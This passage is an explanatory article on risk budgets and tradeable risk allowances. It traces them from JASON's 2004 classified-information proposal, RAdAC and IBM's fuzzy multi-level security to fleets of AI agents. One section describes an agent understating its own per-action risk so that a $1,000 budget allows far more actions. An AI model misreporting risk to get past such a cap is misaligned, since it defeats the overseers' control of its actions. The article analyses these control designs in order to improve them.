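# Risk budgets and tradeable risk allowances for autonomous agents

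## Permissions, approvals and budgets: how they differ

A risk budget is a cap on the total risk that a person, an AI agent or a group of agents may take in a set period. (An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running code or paying invoices.) Whoever manages the budget deducts an amount for each risky action. If too little is left for the next action, it has to wait, or someone with authority has to make an exception. Most organisations instead give people standing permissions or check actions one at a time, and often nobody adds up the total risk of the permitted actions.

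The idea comes from the protection of government secrets. In 2004 JASON, a panel of scientists advising the US Department of Defense, proposed setting a tolerable yearly loss of secrets and sharing information up to that limit, according to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004). *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, by Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), describes how researchers at IBM and the Department of Defense then worked out how to charge individual users for risk. Mohammadi's *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) extended the running total of risk to fleets of AI agents.

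### Clearances and the Bell–LaPadula rule

The US military sorts information into four levels of sensitivity: unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret. A clearance is a standing permission to see information up to one of these levels. People receive one after a background investigation, which is more extensive for higher levels, and they face legal penalties if they mishandle what they see. *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* (Landwehr, 1981) adds that a person with clearance must also need the information for a particular job, and that some subjects, such as nuclear weapons, require a separate clearance for a named compartment.

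Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, turned these rules into mathematics so that a computer could enforce them. In their model a subject S (a running program, standing in for a user) may have access to an object O (a file, say) only if

- clearance of S ≥ classification of O, and
- need-to-know categories of S ⊇ need-to-know categories of O.

The first condition is usually called "no reading up". A later version of the model added "no writing down". Under this rule, a program working at the secret level may not write into a confidential file, because people without a secret clearance could then read what it wrote.

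Bell and LaPadula also proved that checking accesses one by one is enough to keep a system secure under their definition. If the system starts in a secure state, if nobody's clearance and no file's classification changes, and if every new access meets both conditions, then every later state is secure. The proof is a simple induction, since each step adds only permitted pairs of subject and object to a set whose pairs were all permitted. It works because the definition applies to each pair separately. Whether an access is permitted doesn't depend on how many other files the same person has opened, so someone with a secret clearance and the right categories may open one secret file or ten thousand.

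The definition leaves out the chance that a properly cleared reader leaks. Bell and LaPadula did this on purpose, insisting on "absolute rather than probabilistic determinacy". Cheng and colleagues object that a clearance does not guarantee future behaviour, and that most leaks of classified information come from people with high clearances. They reinterpret the 1973 rule as a crude estimate of the probability of a leak, which is 0 if the reader meets the conditions and 1 if not. If the probability is above 0 even for readers who meet the conditions, the total risk grows with the number of files they read. For example, if each file has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being leaked, the chance of at least one leak from ten thousand files is about 1%.

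The rule is also too strict in places. Landwehr thought its main problem was that it forbids many secure operations, so builders of real systems must either give up useful functions or exempt some programs as "trusted". Organisations have the same problem with people, and cope by granting ad hoc exceptions. Cheng and colleagues worry that the risk from these exceptions is hard to account for.

### Checking each action, or keeping a total

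Per-action approval is a check in which a person or a program allows or refuses each action separately. Examples are a manager who signs every purchase order and a program that blocks any payment above $500. Unlike a clearance, which settles a whole class of cases in advance, approval happens at the moment of action and can take account of details such as the amount and the recipient. But an approver can judge each action carefully without knowing what all the actions add up to.

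A budget limits the total risk an agent may take over a period. Before each action, a person or program estimates the action's risk, adds it to the total already recorded for the period, and compares the result with the cap. If the result is within the cap, the action proceeds and its estimated risk counts toward the total. The total resets to zero at the end of the period. An organisation can also combine a budget with a limit on single actions, refusing any action above a set level of risk and counting all the others toward the budget.

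The drawback of a budget that tracks earlier actions is that those actions affect whether a new request is allowed. A request that would be allowed on Monday can be refused on Friday, even though it may be the most valuable action of the week.

### Three measures of risk

Keeping a total requires a unit. A single action might have a 90% chance of no loss, a 6% chance of losing $1,000 and a 4% chance of losing $10,000.

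**Expected loss** is the probability of each harm multiplied by its size, summed over the possible harms. Here it is 0.06 × $1,000 + 0.04 × $10,000 = $460. Cheng and colleagues define risk this way.

**Value-at-risk** is the amount that losses will not exceed, with a stated probability, over a stated period. In this example it is $1,000 at 95%, because the loss is $1,000 or less in 96% of cases and zero in only 90%. Banks have used the measure widely, and people often misdescribe it. Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori point out in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* that it is the least a bank can lose in the worst 5% of cases, not the most.

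**Expected shortfall** is the average loss in those worst cases. The worst 5% here consists of the 4% in which the loss is $10,000 and another 1% in which it is $1,000, so the average is (0.04 × $10,000 + 0.01 × $1,000) / 0.05 = $8,200.

If the largest loss grows from $10,000 to $100,000, the expected loss rises to $4,060 and the expected shortfall to $80,200, but the value-at-risk stays at $1,000. This is partly why regulators switched to expected shortfall in the rules on market risk, a change recorded in the Basel Committee's *Market risk terminology*, part of the international standards for banks.

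For a budget, it matters even more whether the risk measure can be added up. Expected losses can always be added, but values-at-risk cannot. Acerbi and colleagues show this with two bonds that never default together. Each has a 3% chance of repaying 70 instead of 100, and a 2% chance of repaying 90. Measured from the average payoff, each bond's value-at-risk is 8.9, but the pair's is 27.8, well above the sum of 17.8. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) proves that the expected shortfall of a whole is never more than the sum over its parts, so adding up separate charges in this unit may overstate the total but will not understate it.

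### Two hundred small risks

Suppose an AI agent wants to take 200 actions in a day, each with a 0.1% chance of a $10,000 loss. A per-action rule that allows anything with less than a 0.5% chance of loss would allow all 200. But the chance of at least one loss that day is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, and the expected loss is $2,000.

Now suppose the agent has a budget of $1,000 in expected loss. Each action uses 0.001 × $10,000 = $10 of it, so the budget runs out after 100 actions. By then, the chance of at least one loss is about 9.5%. A per-action threshold could not set this limit, because the actions are identical and it would allow either all of them or none.

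| | 1 action | 100 actions | 200 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one loss | 0.1% | 9.5% | 18.1% |
| Sum of the separate chances | 0.1% | 10% | 20% |
| Expected loss | $10 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 95% value-at-risk | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 95% expected shortfall | $200 | about $11,000 | about $13,700 |

The zero in the table is misleading. Each action taken alone has a value-at-risk of zero because its chance of a loss is below 5%. A budget that deducted each action's separate value-at-risk would therefore never run out.

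The $1,000 budget caps only the expected loss, so a single accident could still lose $10,000, ten times the budget. In this example, a quota of 100 actions a day would have worked just as well. A budget improves on a quota only when actions differ in risk, because an action with a 0.4% chance of the same loss then uses $40 of the budget while an ordinary one uses $10. A budget also removes the advantage of splitting a risky action into smaller ones. Under the 0.5% rule, an agent that may not take one action with a 1% chance of loss could take ten at 0.1% each, but the budget charges about $100 either way.

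A more awkward objection is that stopping at 100 actions may be a bad decision. If each action earns $50, every 100 further actions the budget blocks would have earned $5,000 at an expected loss of $1,000. An organisation that cared only about averages would do better to charge the agent $10 per action and let it continue as long as the work was worth more than that. A hard cap makes sense when large losses are disproportionately harmful, or when money can't repair the harm.

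### What the example assumes

The example assumes that the probabilities are known. If the true chance of loss is 0.5% rather than 0.1%, the agent still stops after 100 actions, but by then the expected loss is $5,000 and the chance of at least one loss is 39%. Cheng and colleagues concede that their probabilities are guesses, but argue that every access policy is a guess, usually an unstated one. They require only that a riskier access gets a higher probability. That is a fair answer for deciding which of two requests is more dangerous, but it seems less adequate for a budget. A budget adds up the estimates, so it matters whether one access is twice or twenty times as risky as another.

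The 9.5% figure also assumes that losses are independent. Here there is a useful safeguard, the union bound, which holds for any set of possible failures A₁ to Aₙ:

P(at least one of A₁, …, Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ)

This holds because the right-hand side counts an outcome with three failures three times, while the left-hand side counts it once. So the chance of any loss in 100 actions is at most 10%, however the losses are related. Someone who wants to keep the chance of any failure in 200 actions to at most 5% can allot 0.025% to each action, whether or not the failures are independent.

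The bound does not limit how bad the failure is. If the 100 actions share one weakness, so that they all succeed or all fail together, the chance of any loss drops to 0.1% and the expected loss is still $1,000, but a loss, when it happens, is $1 million. The expected shortfall rises from about $11,000 to $20,000, which is the sum of the 100 separate shortfalls of $200 each.

The bound also fails if the estimated probability of loss is too low, and a shared cause can raise the true probability for every action on the same day. Suppose the chance of loss per action is 0.05% on nineteen days out of twenty and 1% on the twentieth. The average is close to 0.1%, so a charge of $10 per action seems right. On the bad day the agent can still take its 100 actions, but their total expected loss is $10,000.

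Finally, the example assumes that losses can be added, which is true of dollars but often not of secrets. A second leak of the same document may do no further harm, while two harmless documents may be dangerous together. Landwehr calls this the aggregation problem and illustrates it with a picture of the Statue of Liberty and the caption "Location of secret Particle Beam Weapon". Either could be unclassified alone, but the two together might be top secret. How much of the risk budget the caption should use then depends on whether the reader already has the picture.

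### Who sets the charge, who sets the total, and who may trade

Risk budgets differ mainly in how they settle three matters, and a design can be sensible on one of them and careless on another.

A budget cap does little to limit risk if the spender also sets the charge for each action. An agent that declared a 0.01% chance of loss per action when the true chance was 0.1% would pay $1 per action, so a $1,000 budget would let it take 1,000 actions, with a 63% chance of causing at least one loss. An independent party or a formula can set the charge instead, but a formula needs a maintainer who wants it to be accurate.

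The total risk budget is a choice about how much harm an organisation will accept, unlike a probability estimate, which can be right or wrong. Whoever is accountable for the harm should make that choice, which includes the period the budget covers. A budget of $1,000 a day allows $250,000 of expected loss over 250 working days, which the person who approved the daily figure may not have considered.

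A risk budget may or may not let a holder transfer unused allowance to someone else. Cheng and colleagues sketch both versions, as a personal line of credit and as a market in units of risk. Suppose two agents have $1,000 each, and one needs only $400. If it can sell the other $600, more useful work gets done and the combined cap is still $2,000. If allowance is measured in expected loss and charges are accurate, the transfer doesn't raise the total expected loss permitted. But when charges are inaccurate, trading can increase the actual risk, because allowance is worth most to the agent whose actions are undercharged. That agent can outbid the others and use the allowance for actions whose risk the account understates.

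## The 2004 JASON proposal for classified information

JASON, the panel of scientists behind the 2004 proposal, has advised the US government on defence science and technology since 1960. Its members do most of their work in an annual summer study, and about half of their reports are unclassified, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports*. The Nautilus Institute reported that the group had 50 members when it signed a new contract with the Pentagon's research and engineering directorate in June 2002.

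The Pentagon's research and engineering office then asked JASON to review how the government classifies sensitive information, according to The Washington Times (2004). The office wanted to know what was stopping agencies from sharing intelligence with each other, a practice Pentagon officials called "horizontal integration". JASON answered in December 2004 with a 60-page report, *Horizontal Integration: Broader Access Models for Realizing Information Dominance*.

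### Why people worked around the rules

JASON found the classification system so unwieldy, especially in battle, that frustrated soldiers often bypassed it. Clearances came at a "glacially slow" pace, and large numbers of troops were "in practical terms, unclearable". The advisers also wanted intelligence to reach people outside the armed forces. In a passage reprinted in Reason's *Open-Source National Security*, they counted police, firefighters and medical first responders among the front-line troops in the war against terrorism and noted that these groups had almost never had access to national intelligence.

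Some people coped by classifying documents lower than the rules required, often to make them easier to carry between meeting sites. Secrecy News quoted another of JASON's examples, imagery from Predator drones in Iraq. The military treated it as unclassified, and troops protected it with improvised procedures.

In 2009 it emerged that insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan had been intercepting unencrypted drone video. In Computerwoche's *Unencrypted drone video advantageous to U.S. military, despite risks*, David Kahn, who ran a company selling software for encrypted military communications, explained that soldiers without clearances needed the video, and that encrypting it would have meant clearing everyone who used it. He added that the military generally treats "perishable" operational information as unclassified. Leaving the video unencrypted may have been the right decision, since footage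 of a road loses most of its value within hours. But the rules forced a choice between strong protection and wide access, and the troops needed some of both.

### How many secrets to lose

JASON's proposal starts with a decision about how much loss to accept. The advisers wrote that the country could accept losing "X secret and Y top secret documents per year" and a probability Z that an enemy discovers a particular human source or technical capability. They gave no values for X, Y and Z, but all three have to be above zero. Otherwise, they wrote, "all operations stop, because all operations entail some nonzero risk".

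The value of X is a policy choice that depends on how a government weighs losing a secret against sending soldiers on a patrol without information that another office already had. The system that JASON criticised also lost some secrets every year, without anyone having decided how many losses to accept.

JASON proposed that once the government had set a limit on risk, it should share more information until it reached that limit. JASON wanted risk "increased to its tolerable maximum (but no higher)" and rejected the usual aim of minimising it ("That is the wrong metric!"). This goes further than a cap because it treats unused risk as a missed chance to share information. Sharing up to the limit makes sense if people want more information than the limit allows, which is plausible given how many troops had no clearance. If they already have all the useful information, there is no reason to take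 on more risk.

### Pricing each access

To know when sharing has reached the limit, someone has to measure the risk of each access. Cheng and colleagues note that classification levels describe only the damage from disclosure, which is "serious" for secret information and "exceptionally grave" for top secret. JASON wanted to look at the chance that a particular act of sharing leads to a leak, which it called transactional risk.

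This chance depends partly on the medium. JASON called displaying a document once, on a secure terminal, to a person with clearance "soft access", and giving the same person a paper copy "hard access". The paper copy is riskier because its holder can lose it or pass it on, but the document has the same classification either way.

The advisers proposed the risk token as a unit for comparing such cases. In the definition that Cheng and colleagues quote, one token is the risk of letting "the average Secret-cleared individual" see one document for one day, in soft copy only. A paper copy, longer access or a less trustworthy reader would presumably require more tokens.

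Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi (2007), in *Trading in Risk*, describe how JASON planned to introduce the scheme in three phases:

- **Phase zero** measures the risk of each kind of access.
- **Phase one** caps the risk that the organisation will take with any one document.
- **Phase two** caps the total expected harm across the organisation. Each access has a cost in units of harm, which the organisation charges to the person who asked for it. By limiting how many tokens it issues, the organisation limits the total.

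This example uses invented numbers to show how the phases fit together. Suppose one token represents a one-in-a-million chance of losing a secret document, all secret documents are equally valuable, and the government accepts the loss of ten a year. It can then issue 10 million tokens a year, enough to give 5,000 analysts 2,000 each. If viewing a document on a screen for a day uses one token and borrowing a paper copy for a day uses five, an analyst's yearly allowance covers 2,000 viewings or 400 loans. This gives analysts a reason to avoid paper when they can manage without it, which a clearance doesn't.

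The cap on each document protects the most sensitive ones. If the government accepts a 1% chance per year of exposing a particular source, readers of the document naming that source can together spend at most 10,000 tokens on it. Phase two is still necessary because an agency with a million documents, each capped at a 0.1% chance of loss, could lose 1,000 a year on average.

The phrase "afford to lose X" could mean an average or a maximum. If leaks are independent and average ten a year, the government has a 42% chance of losing more than ten in any given year. To be 95% sure of losing no more than ten, it would have to issue only about 6.2 million tokens.

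Leaks are not independent in practice, because one disloyal reader can take many documents at once. The token price reflects the risk from an average reader, so it is far too low for a spy. The personal allowance still helps, because a spy with 2,000 tokens can open at most 2,000 documents on screen in a year, whereas a clearance alone sets no limit.

### What JASON left unsolved

The largest gap is in phase zero. Cheng and colleagues point out that JASON gave no mathematical model for computing the risk of an access or the value of a token. The definition of a token sets the number of tokens for one standard case, but it doesn't help an official decide whether showing a top-secret map to a paramedic with no clearance should require 20 tokens or 20,000.

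Past leaks would be a poor guide to setting prices. If investigators found two leaks among 10 million similar accesses, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average would run from about 0.24 to 7.2 leaks per 10 million, a thirtyfold range, even assuming they had caught every leak. Prices would have to be based mostly on judgement, at least at first. IBM's line of risk credit for each user came with a formula intended to make that judgement consistent.

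JASON was also vague about who should get the tokens. According to Molloy and colleagues, it suggested combining two methods: employees would request tokens from managers, and tokens would pass down the hierarchy from the top. It gave no details or analysis. JASON also mentioned markets and proposed valuing different kinds of token in a common unit so that people could exchange them. Cheng and colleagues compare this exchange to barter. IBM's internal market for risk tokens built on this part of the proposal.

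The distribution of tokens matters because an intelligence officer who has run out may be unable to open an urgent file while a colleague has hundreds to spare. Managers could keep a reserve for emergencies, but they would then be approving exceptions by hand again.

### Objections from Aftergood and Leonard

Steven Aftergood, who wrote Secrecy News for the Federation of American Scientists, called the JASON report a penetrating critique. But he objected that it didn't consider how the existing system serves the political and bureaucratic interests of government agencies, or the obstacles to replacing it.

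*A LAB -- FOR SECURITY POLICY?* (2003) reports Aftergood's view that bureaucrats were blocking every attempt at change, and his suggestion of a "laboratory" inside the government to test new security policies on a small scale. A failed experiment there would not become a national disaster. JASON's scheme would have suited such a laboratory. One office could have run it for a year, with a small supply of tokens, and compared what its staff read and leaked with what they had read and leaked the year before.

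The objection also applies to the design itself, because an agency that overclassifies documents to keep control of them could also overprice them by exaggerating the harm that a leak would cause. Outsiders might find an inflated price easier to challenge than an inflated classification, because they could compare it with the prices of similar documents. But someone outside the agency would need the authority to lower it.

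William Leonard, who ran the Information Security Oversight Office, the federal government's secrecy watchdog, broadly agreed with JASON's criticisms, but he told The Washington Times that there was a "vast distinction" between the battlefield and the bureaucracy in Washington. Changes after the September 11, 2001 attacks had also given agencies more freedom to share secrets in emergencies, even with people not authorised to see them.

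JASON had anticipated the point about emergencies and replied that this kind of flexibility is very hard to calibrate. An emergency rule lets an official set aside the normal limits, but it doesn't indicate how much extra risk is reasonable or how much colleagues have already taken under it.

Leonard also pointed out that the rules state what agencies may classify, but never what they must. Each agency writes its own guidance. This suggests that agencies could fix much of the problem themselves by classifying less. That would help with documents that should never have been secret, but would do little for a soldier without a clearance who needs a document that really is sensitive. The military treated the Predator imagery, which was sensitive, as unclassified.

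### RAdAC: weighing risk against need

The US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, worked on a different answer to the same problem, called risk-adaptable access control (RAdAC). *Using the Flask Security Architecture to Facilitate Risk Adaptable Access Controls*, by Gregory and Loscocco, both of the agency, described RAdAC as an important emerging technology.

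*Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, an undated concept paper, sets out the design. It starts from the premise that commanders in the field already share secrets under poor security when an operation depends on it, while computer systems check only clearance and need-to-know. The paper doesn't mention JASON, so it and the JASON proposal may be independent responses to the same complaints.

RAdAC handles each request in seven steps:

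1. The system estimates the security risk of the access. It considers how trustworthy the person is, how secure the computers and networks are, and how dangerous the location is, as well as the value of the information and who has had access to it before.
2. It compares this risk with the level that policy accepts for the information.
3. If the risk is acceptable, it checks whether policy also requires proof of operational need, meaning how far the success of a mission depends on sharing the information. If not, it grants access.
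4. If the risk is too high, it checks whether policy lets operational need override that kind of risk. If not, it refuses.
5. Where need matters, it assesses the person's need from facts such as their unit, location or rank. It may ask a supervisor to vouch for them.
6. It compares the need with what policy requires, and grants or refuses access.
7. It records the decision and the reasons for it, so that officials can adjust the policy later.

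Suppose a platoon under heavy fire asks for the position of an enemy unit, and the information comes from a secret source. The soldiers have no clearances and the enemy might capture their radio, so the risk is above the normal limit. If policy allows an override for troops in combat, the system can still release the position. If the same soldiers made the request on a quiet day, the system could refuse it. Officials could also tighten the rules for everyone during a cyberattack.

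RAdAC approves each action separately, using a more sophisticated test than a clearance check. It has no tokens and no cap on total risk. If a thousand urgent requests arrive in a week and need outweighs risk in each, RAdAC can grant them all. Its designers knew this could matter, observing that commanders who share secrets may understand the local consequences but not "the enterprise-wide effects". The first step considers previous access to a document, so RAdAC could treat a widely read document as riskier. This would work a little like JASON's cap on each document, but none of the seven steps limits total risk across documents.

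The schemes also differ in who judges whether an access is worthwhile. JASON would leave this to users, whose limited allowance gives them a reason to skip documents of marginal value. RAdAC leaves it to policy and supervisors. A RAdAC user gives up nothing by claiming an urgent need, so the system has to check such claims, and a soldier in combat may not have time to wait for a supervisor. However, RAdAC can give a platoon under fire priority over a clerk with a routine query. Under JASON's scheme, a soldier without tokens could be denied a document that a clerk with spare tokens could see.

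A system could combine the two ideas by judging each request by risk and need, as in RAdAC, and charging every approved access to a budget. Neither scheme specifies what the system should do when an urgent request arrives and the budget is empty.

### What the government did next

RAdAC's designers did not expect anyone to implement it fully until "2016 and beyond". The system would need reliable information about people nobody had investigated, and the designers wondered whether a "mini background investigation" could be done online. It would have to turn officials' intentions into rules that a computer could follow, and reconcile conflicting rules from different agencies and foreign governments. It would also have to calculate risks consistently and almost instantly. The designers also expected cultural and legal resistance, since many officials would regard giving secrets to uncleared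 people as illegal. Gregory and Loscocco added that commonly used computer systems could not reliably support RAdAC, though they thought developers could build the capability from existing technology.

Risk tokens were no closer to everyday use in 2007, when Molloy and colleagues listed questions that had to be answered before organisations could deploy them successfully, including how much risk to take and how to distribute it. The complaints that had prompted the JASON study also continued. In 2008 a congressionally ordered review of the national security system found that classification "remains a major impediment" to sharing between agencies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *National Security Reform and Classification Policy* (2008).

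Intelligence officials did accept JASON's premise that some risk is unavoidable. In March 2017 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees US intelligence, told the agencies that eliminating risk was not an acceptable basis for deciding what to classify. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that a government commission had recommended much the same in 1994, to little effect. The federation complained that supporters of "risk management" rarely give examples of information that they would release but a more cautious official would withhold. Setting values for X, Y and Z would have been one way to make the principle concrete.

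The Federation of American Scientists reported that in 2018 the Defense Department asked companies for software that could determine in real time how to classify information and whether a particular person may see it. This suggests that neither RAdAC nor a token scheme had become standard across the department fourteen years after the JASON report. It is less clear whether any agency ran a small or secret trial of either.

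The Navy's data chief, Sasala, described a similar gap in an interview with Seapower. Sasala said the Navy gives all data the same level of protection and doesn't currently account for how quickly information loses its value. Sasala's example was the location of a man on a roof, which is useless five minutes later.

Access to secrets can still change abruptly for large numbers of people. Lamothe and Horton (2026) report in *Pentagon cuts access to classified information amid Iran war concerns* that the Pentagon removed decades of classified documents from a portal on its secret-level network after a newspaper described senior officers' concerns about the war. Under JASON's scheme, officials could have raised the price of those documents instead, so people who badly needed one could still have read it. Whether that would have been safer depends on whether anyone could have estimated the right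 price.

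## IBM's line of risk credit for each user

JASON proposed charging people for risk but gave no way to calculate the charge. IBM offered one in a patent application filed in May 2005, five months after the JASON report, for work done under a Defense Department contract. *System and method for fuzzy multi-level security* (Cheng, Halevi and colleagues, 2009) describes how to estimate the risk when a particular person reads a particular document. "Multi-level security" is the usual name for a system of clearances and classification levels. IBM's version is "fuzzy" because it replaces the yes-or-no clearance check with a sliding scale.

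In 2007 Cheng and colleagues added a line of risk credit for each user, which works somewhat like a credit card.

### Free, charged and refused

When a user asks for a document, the system estimates the expected loss from granting the request and compares it with two limits. If the risk is below the soft boundary, the user gets the document free. If it is above the hard boundary, the system refuses, however much credit the user has. Between the two, the system grants access and deducts the excess from the user's credit:

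charge = risk − soft boundary

An organisation can divide this middle range into several bands, with stricter precautions in the higher ones. The system might log everything the user does, run the user's program in isolation, or slow the flow of information. Security officers can move the boundaries as the organisation's tolerance for risk changes.

Users decide when a document is worth the credit, without waiting for a supervisor to approve an exception. The organisation periodically compares the value of each user's results with the risk charged. It rewards users who get a high return on that risk and may raise their credit lines. The record of purchases also helps officers correct the ordinary rules. For example, a team that buys the same kind of access every week probably needs a different clearance.

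Judging people by this ratio could discourage useful work. Suppose one analyst uses 1,000 units of risk to produce results worth 5,000, and another uses 4,000 to produce results worth 12,000. The ratios are 5 and 3, so the first analyst looks better. But the second analyst's results exceed the risk by 8,000, and the first's by only 4,000. Rewarding the difference instead of the ratio would avoid this problem.

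*Risk Adaptive Information Flow Based Access Control* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2017), a later IBM patent, suggests setting the initial size of each credit line by passing a total down the hierarchy, with each supervisor dividing a share among the staff below. Alternatively, users could request units and justify each request, or trade units with each other. The patent also suggests giving more credit to people with a good reputation, based partly on scores from their colleagues.

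### Estimating the chance of a leak

IBM measures risk as expected loss, which is the value of a document (the damage from a leak) multiplied by the probability of disclosure. Classification levels usually reflect orders of magnitude of damage, so IBM sets the value at a^ol, where ol is the document's level and a is a number such as 10. If a is 10 and value is measured in dollars, a leaked level-7 document costs about $10 million.

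For the probability, IBM separates deliberate leaks from accidental ones. The estimate for deliberate leaks starts with a temptation index:

TI = a^−(sl − ol) / (m − ol)

The user's clearance level is sl. With a = 10, the top of the fraction grows tenfold for each level the document is above the user's clearance. The bottom shrinks as the document's level approaches m, so a highly sensitive document is more tempting than a minor one even to readers with the right clearance. At level m the index becomes infinite, and IBM wants a person to decide instead of a computer.

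An S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, turns the index into a probability between 0 and 1:

P₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(TI − mid)))

The parameter mid is the index at which the probability reaches 50%, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. If k is very large, the probability jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 at a single point, much as in the Bell–LaPadula rule.

The second probability covers accidents such as a slip of the tongue. It depends on the document's categories, for example a particular company or weapon:

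P₂ = the largest value of P_c × (1 − w_c) among the document's categories

P_c is the chance that a reader lets something slip about category c. The term w_c, from 0 to 1, measures how willing the organisation is to accept such slips from this user, which depends on how much the user needs the information. In a simplified version from the 2017 patent, Cheng and colleagues score each user's need from 0 to 1. The formula counts none of the slip probability for users who score above 0.9, 10% of it for scores from 0.81 to 0.90, and all of it for scores up to 0.10. If the chance of a slip is 2%, P₂ is 0, 0.2% or 2% respectively.

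The overall probability of disclosure is P₁ + P₂ − P₁P₂, the chance that at least one of two independent leaks occurs. However, P₂ understates the chance of an accidental leak because it leaves out accidents by people who badly need the secret, a risk the organisation has already accepted.

### A worked example

Let a = 10, m = 5, k = 1 and mid = 5. A document at level ol is worth 10^ol units, the soft boundary is 1, and there are no accidental leaks.

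When a level-2 user opens a level-2 document, the temptation index is 1 / (5 − 2) = 0.33, and the sigmoid gives a probability of 0.93%. The document is worth 100, so the risk is about 0.93 and access uses no risk credit. If the same user opens a level-3 document, the index is 10 / (5 − 3) = 5 and the probability is 50%. The document is worth 1,000, so the risk is 500 and access uses 499 of the user's credit. A credit line of 5,000 covers ten such documents.

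The same formulas give the risk of every other combination:

| | Level-1 user | Level-2 user | Level-3 user | Level-4 user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 document | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Level-2 document | 15.9 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Level-3 document | 1,000 | 500 | 11.0 | 7.0 |
| Level-4 document | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,933 | 180 |

A hard boundary of 5,000 would keep level-4 documents from everyone without a level-4 clearance, but level-4 users would still use 179 units of risk credit for each one, although their clearance already covers it. Raising the soft boundary to 180 would let them read these documents without using credit, but it would also let level-1 users do the same with level-2 documents, which the Bell–LaPadula rule forbids. The formula is consistent here, since the expected loss is higher in the level-4 case, so an organisation would have to give much larger credit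 lines to people who handle its most sensitive documents.

With these settings, the sigmoid also gives a minimum leak probability of 0.67%, even for the most trustworthy reader and the least sensitive document. Cheng and colleagues use mid = 3 in their illustration, which raises the minimum to 4.7%. At that rate, if leaks were independent, someone who read 100 documents would have a 99% chance of leaking at least one. Raising k or mid lowers the minimum, so the problem lies more in the sample settings than in the method.

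### The risk that nobody pays for

Cheng and colleagues write that an organisation's total risk is "always below the sum of all lines of risk credit", but the example contradicts this. If the level-2 user opens 1,000 level-2 documents, each adds 0.93 units of risk, or about 930 in total, and none of it is charged to the user's credit line. With a credit line of 500, the user can also open one level-3 document. The total risk is then about 1,430, nearly three times the credit line.

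Paid accesses leave some risk uncharged too, because the user pays only the part above the soft boundary. In general,

total risk ≤ total credit + soft boundary × number of accesses

The claim is therefore true only of charged risk. The credit lines do not limit total risk without a limit on the number of accesses.

This gap is most serious for theft by insiders. A spy with a level-2 clearance could copy every level-2 document in the organisation without using any credit, whereas under JASON's proposal each document would have used up tokens. Most leaks of classified information come from people with high clearances, so it is odd that IBM's scheme doesn't count routine access.

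The soft boundary arguably marks the risk that an organisation accepts as a normal part of business, with credit needed only for exceptions. This is a sensible way to control exceptions, but the organisation would still have to count routine accesses to know its total risk.

Another remedy is to charge the full risk of every access. In the 2017 patent, Cheng and colleagues describe this rule in one passage but charge only for the excess in another. In their flow chart, access at or below the soft boundary uses no credit. Charging the full risk would cap the total estimated risk, apart from the accepted slips that P₂ excludes. But routine reading would then use up credit, and people might be unable to do their ordinary work near the end of the period.

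### System S and the imagined brokerage

IBM built its method into a prototype called System S, which analyses continuous streams of data such as news and market prices. The researchers designed it around an imaginary firm, the "Brokerage of the Future", whose traders ask questions about stocks. The system assembles an analysis from public sources, expensive private data and the firm's own models. Each important stock has its own category, which the firm uses to control who sees information about it. A specialist in packaged food can see detailed estimates for food companies, while other traders see only a general forecast.

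These categories don't suit a hedge fund manager who occasionally bets heavily on one stock and can't predict which. Clearing the manager for every stock would expose most of the firm's secrets, but with no clearance the manager would have only general forecasts, which aren't detailed enough for a large bet. Under IBM's method, the manager has partial membership in all the major categories and a risk budget to use for access to information on whichever stock matters that week. The firm could also relax the boundaries during a market crisis, when delay might do more harm than a leak, and tighten them afterwards.

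System S handles a question as follows:

1. The organisation sets a cap on its total risk and divides it among users.
2. A user asks a question and states the most risk to spend on the answer.
3. A planning program works out how sensitive an answer the user can afford, and offers several ways to produce one.
4. The user chooses a plan, and the system deducts its risk from the user's budget.

If the level-2 user from the worked example offers 600 units, the planner can accept a disclosure probability of up to 60% for a level-3 answer, which is worth 1,000 units. The probability of disclosure through temptation is already 50%, so the probability of accidental disclosure can be at most 20% (0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6). For a level-4 answer, 600 units would cover a probability of only 6%, and temptation alone makes a leak almost certain, so the planner rules that answer out. It can also offer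 a plan that removes sensitive details and uses less credit, so the user can judge whether those details are worth the extra credit.

In step 4, System S deducts the plan's entire risk, unlike the credit line described elsewhere in the paper. It also gives each answer above the user's clearance a unique label, so access to one answer doesn't give the user access to other documents at the same level.

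The prototype showed that a computer could calculate these charges and plan within a cap. Cheng and colleagues report no trial with users, no data on leaks, and no comparison of how much information people shared with and without risk credit. The prototype wasn't ready to protect real secrets because its hypervisors, the software that keeps programs apart on a shared machine, did not enforce the Bell–LaPadula rules. The researchers also warned that their risk system could be an attractive target. An attacker who lowered one estimated probability could reduce or eliminate the charges for many documents.

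Two years later, *A New Schema for Security in Dynamic Uncertain Environments* (Agrawal, 2009), another IBM report, listed the "missing pieces" of such a system. They included a working implementation of risk tokens, a way to monitor leaks, and methods for estimating the risk and benefit of each access.

Agrawal also describes a theoretical model by Srivatsa and colleagues in which the system gives each user a budget for a fixed period and restricts access if it detects leaks. A malicious user can leak an amount proportional to the budget multiplied by the variance of the leak estimates, so halving the typical error would cut the leakage by three quarters. Agrawal concludes that reducing the error matters more than detecting leaks sooner. IBM's periodic review covers only results and charged risk, so it would miss a productive user who was also leaking.

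### Fuzzy rules and late precautions

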